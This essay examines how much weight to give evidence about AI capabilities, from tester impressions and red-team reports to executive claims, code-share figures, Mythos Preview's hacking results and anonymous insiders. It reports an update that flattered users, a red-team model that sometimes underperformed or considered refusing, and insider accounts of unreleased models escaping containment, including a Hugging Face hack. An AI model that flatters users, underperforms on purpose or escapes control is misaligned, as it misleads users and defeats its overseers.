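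The other evidence looked good, since the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But none of the standard tests specifically tracked flattery. OpenAI launched the update, began to withdraw it within days, and called the launch "the wrong call". It promised to block future launches because of qualitative evidence if necessary, even when user tests look good.

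The user tests counted things like thumbs-up ratings, which are also informal impressions, and people tend to rate a flattering chatbot highly. So this wasn't simply a case of human judgment beating measurement. A few practised testers noticed something that a larger number of ordinary users either missed or enjoyed.

The testers' warning was also vague. They hadn't identified flattery, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, points out that odd models are common during development and that relying on qualitative judgments feels risky. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine.

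Suppose one update in ten has a serious problem, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the bad updates and 30% of the good ones. Of 100 updates, they will feel uneasy about 8 bad ones and 27 good ones, so an update that makes them uneasy has a 23% chance of a serious problem, up from 10%. That is enough to delay a launch for a few days while someone works out what feels wrong and tests for it, though probably not enough to cancel it.

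### Anthropic's "Impressions"

The Mythos Preview system card was Anthropic's first to include a section called "Impressions". The public couldn't use the model, so the company gathered observations and striking outputs from its staff. Staff described the model as less deferential than earlier ones and inclined to write densely, as if the reader already knew the context. Part of the section is the model's summary of what staff had written about it in internal discussions.

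Anthropic asks readers to treat these observations as "illustrative, rather than as evidence" for or against its formal tests. That caution is reasonable for claims about how the model usually behaves, since the company chose outputs that were striking or amusing. It goes too far for the outputs themselves, since each one proves that the model can produce such a thing. Impressions can also suggest what to examine next. For example, staff noticed that the model tended to wind down conversations early, and Anthropic saw the same tendency when it had the model talk to itself.

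Anthropic gives impressions far more weight elsewhere in the same document, notably in judging that the model couldn't replace researchers. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on a later system card, argues that Anthropic's evaluations for its higher danger thresholds have drifted towards "largely vibe checks" because the models keep passing the formal tests. Impressions used to settle such questions need the same scrutiny as other evidence.

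### Making a report more useful

Complete records let other people correct a mistaken conclusion that they couldn't have caught from a rating or a summary. In one task in Hong's trial, 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials seemed to have chosen the right ones, but only 12 finished the task. This made a lack of hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans later went back to the participants' notebooks and chats for *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026). They found that only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt, partly because the models had given wrong advice. Newer models no longer make several of those mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger benefit.

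It also helps if someone other than the red-teamer repeats the important successes and grades the results, ideally without knowing who had AI. In Hong's trial, the staff who assessed samples didn't know this, and the researchers registered their main measure of success in advance. They later lowered the standard for one task, but they disclosed the change and made it before they knew which participants had used AI. A red team could similarly write down its rating scale, and what score would change the decision, before anyone uses the model. Having a few people attempt the same work without the model would give the ratings a baseline.

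Finally, a report should include which version the red-teamers used, what tools they had and how long they spent. Anthropic's biology red-teamers used an earlier version of Mythos 5 without its usual safeguards, but even that version sometimes considered refusing or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks. Anthropic doesn't think this changed its conclusions, but readers can judge that only because the company reported it.

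## How much do executives' and insiders' claims tell us?

When an executive announces a breakthrough, outsiders usually have no transcripts or test results to check the claim against, so they have to treat it as testimony. Even an honest, knowledgeable speaker can be a poor guide, because they may say much the same encouraging things about every new model. A claim is good evidence only if the speaker is much more likely to make it when it is true than when it is false.

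### How far a claim should move someone

The ratio of those two chances is called the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule uses it to turn a belief held before the claim into a belief held after it:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the claim if true / chance of the claim if false)

Suppose Nadia, an investor, thinks there is a 40% chance that a new model can do an accountant's job. Her odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. The company's chief executive then says the model can do it. If he would say so 90% of the time when it was true and 60% of the time when it was false, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and Nadia's odds rise to 1, or a 50% chance. A careful engineer might make the same claim 70% of the time when it was true and 10% of the time when it was false. That likelihood ratio is 7, which would raise Nadia's estimate from 40% to about 82%.

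| Speaker | Makes the claim if true | Makes the claim if false | Belief after the claim | Belief after silence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chief executive | 90% | 60% | 50% | 14% |
| Careful engineer | 70% | 10% | 82% | 18% |

The executive is more likely than the engineer to announce a real success, but his announcement is weaker evidence than the engineer's because he makes so many false ones. If Nadia would normally have heard from him by now and hasn't, his silence is strong evidence against a success, and her belief in one should fall from 40% to 14%.

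Nobody knows these percentages for a real executive. The calculation is still useful because it makes people imagine what the same speaker would have said about a disappointing model.

### What changes the ratio

Although insiders have used models that nobody else has seen, which should make them less likely to be wrong, even they see only part of what a model can do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that developers can't truly know a model's abilities "until they're deployed to a million people", according to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*.

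Commercial interest makes a claim weaker evidence, because it gives people a reason to make the claim whether or not it is true. Vague wording has a similar effect. An executive could say that a model "transforms research" whether it saved scientists an hour a week or replaced them, so the phrase gives readers little help in working out which is the case.

Selective announcement can mislead people even when every announced result is accurate. Suppose the engineer's 70% and 10% are the chances that a model sets a record on one test if it is a real advance and if it isn't. If the company runs ten such tests and announces any records it sets, a real advance will almost certainly produce at least one. But a model that isn't a real advance will produce at least one 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), if the results are independent. The ratio falls from 7 to about 1.5, and Nadia's belief rises only to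 51%.

Investors can sue over materially false statements in the documents a company files to sell shares. A figure in those documents therefore deserves more trust than a remark on a podcast, provided the figure is precise enough for someone to prove it false.

People also have less reason to invent statements that hurt their own interests, so Anthropic's admission that its count of code overstates its productivity gain is more believable. But it can be hard to tell what an AI company's interests are, since a warning that a model is dangerous also advertises how powerful it is.

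### The Erdős problems

In October 2025, OpenAI staff made a claim about mathematics that was soon discredited. The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind many hard problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks which are still open. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* describes how the claim grew. The mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that the model had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. According to The Decoder, other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.

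Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, and the site had listed them as open only because Bloom didn't know of those papers. Weil deleted the post.

Weil had excellent access to GPT-5, but judging whether a problem was unsolved required knowledge of the mathematical literature, which Bloom knew better. The colleagues who repeated his claim made it look better supported, but they added little evidence if they were relying on the same list.

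AI has since solved famous open problems. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Anyone who decided after Weil's post to ignore all such announcements would have been badly wrong a year later.

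The starting belief matters as much as the speaker. With a likelihood ratio of 1.5, someone who gives a claim a 5% chance of being true should move to about 7%, while someone who starts at 90% should move to about 93%. It was reasonable to doubt Weil's post in 2025, and it would be reasonable to take a similar one more seriously now. In mathematics, people don't have to rely on testimony for long, because others can check the proof.

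### How much of Anthropic's code does AI write?

At the same event in March 2025, Amodei said he thought AI would be writing 90% of "the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months it "may" be writing essentially all of it. Fortune (2025) quoted the second forecast accurately but changed "may" to "will" in its photo caption.

About seven months later, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the 90% prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether the model really wrote 90% of all the company's code, Amodei said it did on many teams, but not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that the share was nearer 50%, counting lines that engineers had merged into a shared codebase. The share was probably closer to 90% if the count included all useful code, such as single-use scripts.

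Redwood relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders had to weigh one piece of testimony against another. Redwood's author also had a small interest in the answer, having predicted that Amodei would be wrong. But Redwood specified what it was counting and had much less money at stake.

Later figures came from the company and its staff. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a post by Boris Cherny, the engineer behind Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. He wrote that AI had produced all of his code for more than two months and "pretty much 100%" of the code across the company. In October, *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) cited the company's filing to sell shares for the figure that Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September.

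| Date of the figure | Share written by AI | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 (Amodei's prediction) | 90% within three to six months | "The code", with no definition |
| About October 2025 (Redwood Research) | About 50% | Merged lines at Anthropic |
| January 2026 (Cherny) | "Pretty much 100%" | Code at Anthropic, with no definition |
| May 2026 (Anthropic) | More than 80% | Merged code at Anthropic |
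| September 2026 (Anthropic's filing) | More than 90% | "Contributions" to Anthropic's code, with no definition |

Cherny's figure was probably too high for merged code, because a company with a share near 100% in May probably wouldn't have reported it as "more than 80%". He may have generalised from his own work and that of the people around him.

If a "contribution" means roughly the same as merged code, Anthropic passed 90% 14 to 18 months after Amodei's prediction, rather than the three to six months he predicted. This fits Todd's finding that company leaders have been slightly too optimistic about timing. But Amodei seemed to be talking about programming in general, and a figure for one AI company can't show how much of the world's code AI writes.

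Montoro points out that a "contribution" in the filing could be a line, an edit or a set of changes, and that the filing doesn't specify how much of the code is used without human changes. Liability gives Anthropic a reason to avoid a false number, but it is hard to prove a number false when nobody has defined what it measures. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also warns that third parties haven't independently verified several of the company's operating metrics, and its cover states that the US regulator has not judged the document's accuracy.

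According to the filing, average daily code per engineer in the third quarter was also more than 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic had put the second quarter at 8 times. Part of the jump may be real, since better models came out in between, but the two figures were defined differently. The earlier one was for code merged by a typical engineer, while the later one was an average of code "contributed", and a few people running many AI agents could raise an average a great deal.

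Even an accurate figure for the share of code AI writes can be less impressive than it sounds. In 2024, people wrote nearly all of Anthropic's code. If each engineer kept writing as much by hand and AI supplied everything else, an eightfold rise in output would put AI's share at 88%, and a 45-fold rise would put it at 98%. So the share can be very high because people ask for a lot of extra code. Redwood guessed in 2025 that even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it so easy to produce code of little value.

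Redwood said it put little trust in Amodei's offhand remarks but believed precise claims in Anthropic's system cards, because the company has more ways of catching errors there. That rule seems sensible, and it would favour the May figure, which is more clearly defined, even though the September filing carries more legal risk.

### "PhD-level" and "the AGI era"

Some claims are too vague for any result to disprove. Futurism's *Do the Math* notes in its account of the Erdős episode that OpenAI promoted GPT-5 as having "PhD-level" intelligence. This could mean that the model answers exam questions written for doctoral students, or that it can carry out the years of original research a doctorate requires. Supporters could point out that finding forgotten papers is useful work that doctoral students do, and critics could reply that GPT-5 hadn't produced the new proofs OpenAI's staff had credited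 it with. Both would be right, because there is no agreed test for the label.

OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra has the same problem. Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended a press briefing in September 2026 by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) quotes an account of the briefing in which Brockman called artificial general intelligence a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel" that its era had begun. When someone asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

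Brockman also said that the term AGI no longer had contractual consequences, as it had under an earlier agreement with Microsoft. That makes the claim easier to make and therefore weaker evidence. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

OpenAI's charter has a more demanding definition, describing AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). Researchers could test whether Astra meets this definition by choosing a representative set of jobs, weighting them by what employers pay, and comparing Astra working alone with the people who do those jobs now. Saying that it isn't unreasonable to feel an era has begun doesn't commit OpenAI to any particular result on such a test.

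The lack of a test for AGI also weakens the objections. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports on Australian specialists who dispute the claim, but people who disagree about whether Astra is AGI may agree entirely about what it can do. Astra's 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3 is much better evidence of its ability than either side's use of the term.

Claims that sound more precise can be almost as hard to check. In *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) note that Anthropic released two models in the same week and called them the "most advanced models for coding and knowledge work". People could in principle test that claim, but Campsie and colleagues found that developers often choose different benchmarks, or run the same one with different tools and settings. More than one company can therefore truthfully say its model is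 best on the tests it reports.

### Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability

Anthropic made much more specific claims in April 2026, when it decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) described the model as "a leap" in finding and exploiting software flaws, and said the model had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model so they could secure their software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

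Outsiders could check some of these claims. Anthropic described a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg, both of which developers had already fixed. For many other flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file describing the flaw. When Anthropic releases the file, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had those details in April.

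Holding back the model cost Anthropic sales, which makes it a little easier to believe that the company was really worried. But the decision also brought publicity and stopped most people from testing the model. A sceptic quoted in Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* complained that Anthropic was advertising a powerful model that others couldn't evaluate, and that it was unclear what part people had played in finding the flaws.

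The UK government's AI Security Institute did get access, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found the model "a step up" over earlier ones, with a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Quinn reports that the institute couldn't determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate abilities. It combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index to measure exploitation. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

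Some critics had argued that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equally good. Epoch AI found that they were partly right, because some of the published results were for an early version of Mythos Preview that did perform much like GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic's partners received was considerably stronger, but several of the older benchmarks were too easy to show the difference.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record rose to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Such a rise would be likely if Mythos Preview were much better at finding flaws, but it would also be fairly likely if organisations had spent far more on looking for them, which they had. The rise therefore does little to show which explanation is right.

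Reports from users were mixed. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, thought Mythos Preview was as good as elite security researchers. The maintainers of curl, heavily checked software for transferring data, had already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. That is a hard test, though, because even an excellent tool will find little if few flaws remain. Running an older model on the same software with the same budget would measure the improvement more fairly.

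Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploiting flaws, but that earlier models were already very good at finding them. It thought the model's main advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws mattered.

Anthropic's announcement was therefore right about one of the two abilities and possibly overstated the other. A month later, company researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) were more specific. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, they called exploit development the "step-change" and said it had concerned them most, which is close to what Epoch AI found. It would have been a mistake to dismiss the April announcement as marketing, because the danger was real, but a reader who took all of it at face value would have credited the new model with some things that older ones could already do.

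### Anonymous insiders

People who criticise their employer or warn about it deserve the same scrutiny as people who promote it. On 24 November 2026, the news outlet Axios published Mills's report of growing alarm inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Her sources said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been "difficult, if not impossible" to contain or control in internal tests. They also said that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release them.

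Mills cites more than two dozen sources, so it's unlikely that one or two people invented the story. But the sources probably share many of the same influences, as colleagues often do, so they may amount to only a few independent judgments. Worried people may also be more likely to talk to a reporter. Anthropic's own survey in 2026 got answers from 1,334 employees, so two dozen people could be a small minority, and the number of sources doesn't show how many people "many" refers to.

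It is also unclear how much the sources had seen for themselves. Mills says they were familiar with the internal debates and that some had direct knowledge of what releasing the models would mean. Some of the people she spoke to about those debates worked outside the two companies. She doesn't specify how many had used the unreleased models or watched the tests in which control failed, which matters because someone who ran such a test is a much better witness to it than someone who heard colleagues argue about it.

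Anonymous sources can exaggerate without being held to account, but they can also reveal things that could get them fired. Their motives probably differ between the claims. Employees who own shares may benefit if people think their company has a very powerful secret model. They have less to gain from reports that the company can't control the model, so that claim is somewhat more credible. But employees who want their company to slow down have a reason to stress the danger.

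Public evidence supports the claim about power, since an unreleased model produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The claim about control also has some support, since Mills notes that unreleased models were responsible for the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That incident shows that containment failed at least once, but it doesn't show that containment is impossible. Some of the sources themselves believed that the companies could fix the problem, while others wanted them to stop training new models.

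Neither company denied the account in the replies that Mills quotes. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. A company that thought the report was baseless would probably have said so, so the replies are modest evidence for the report. But they are weak evidence for its most alarming details, because a company may prefer to make a general statement about safety than to argue publicly over what happened in a particular test.
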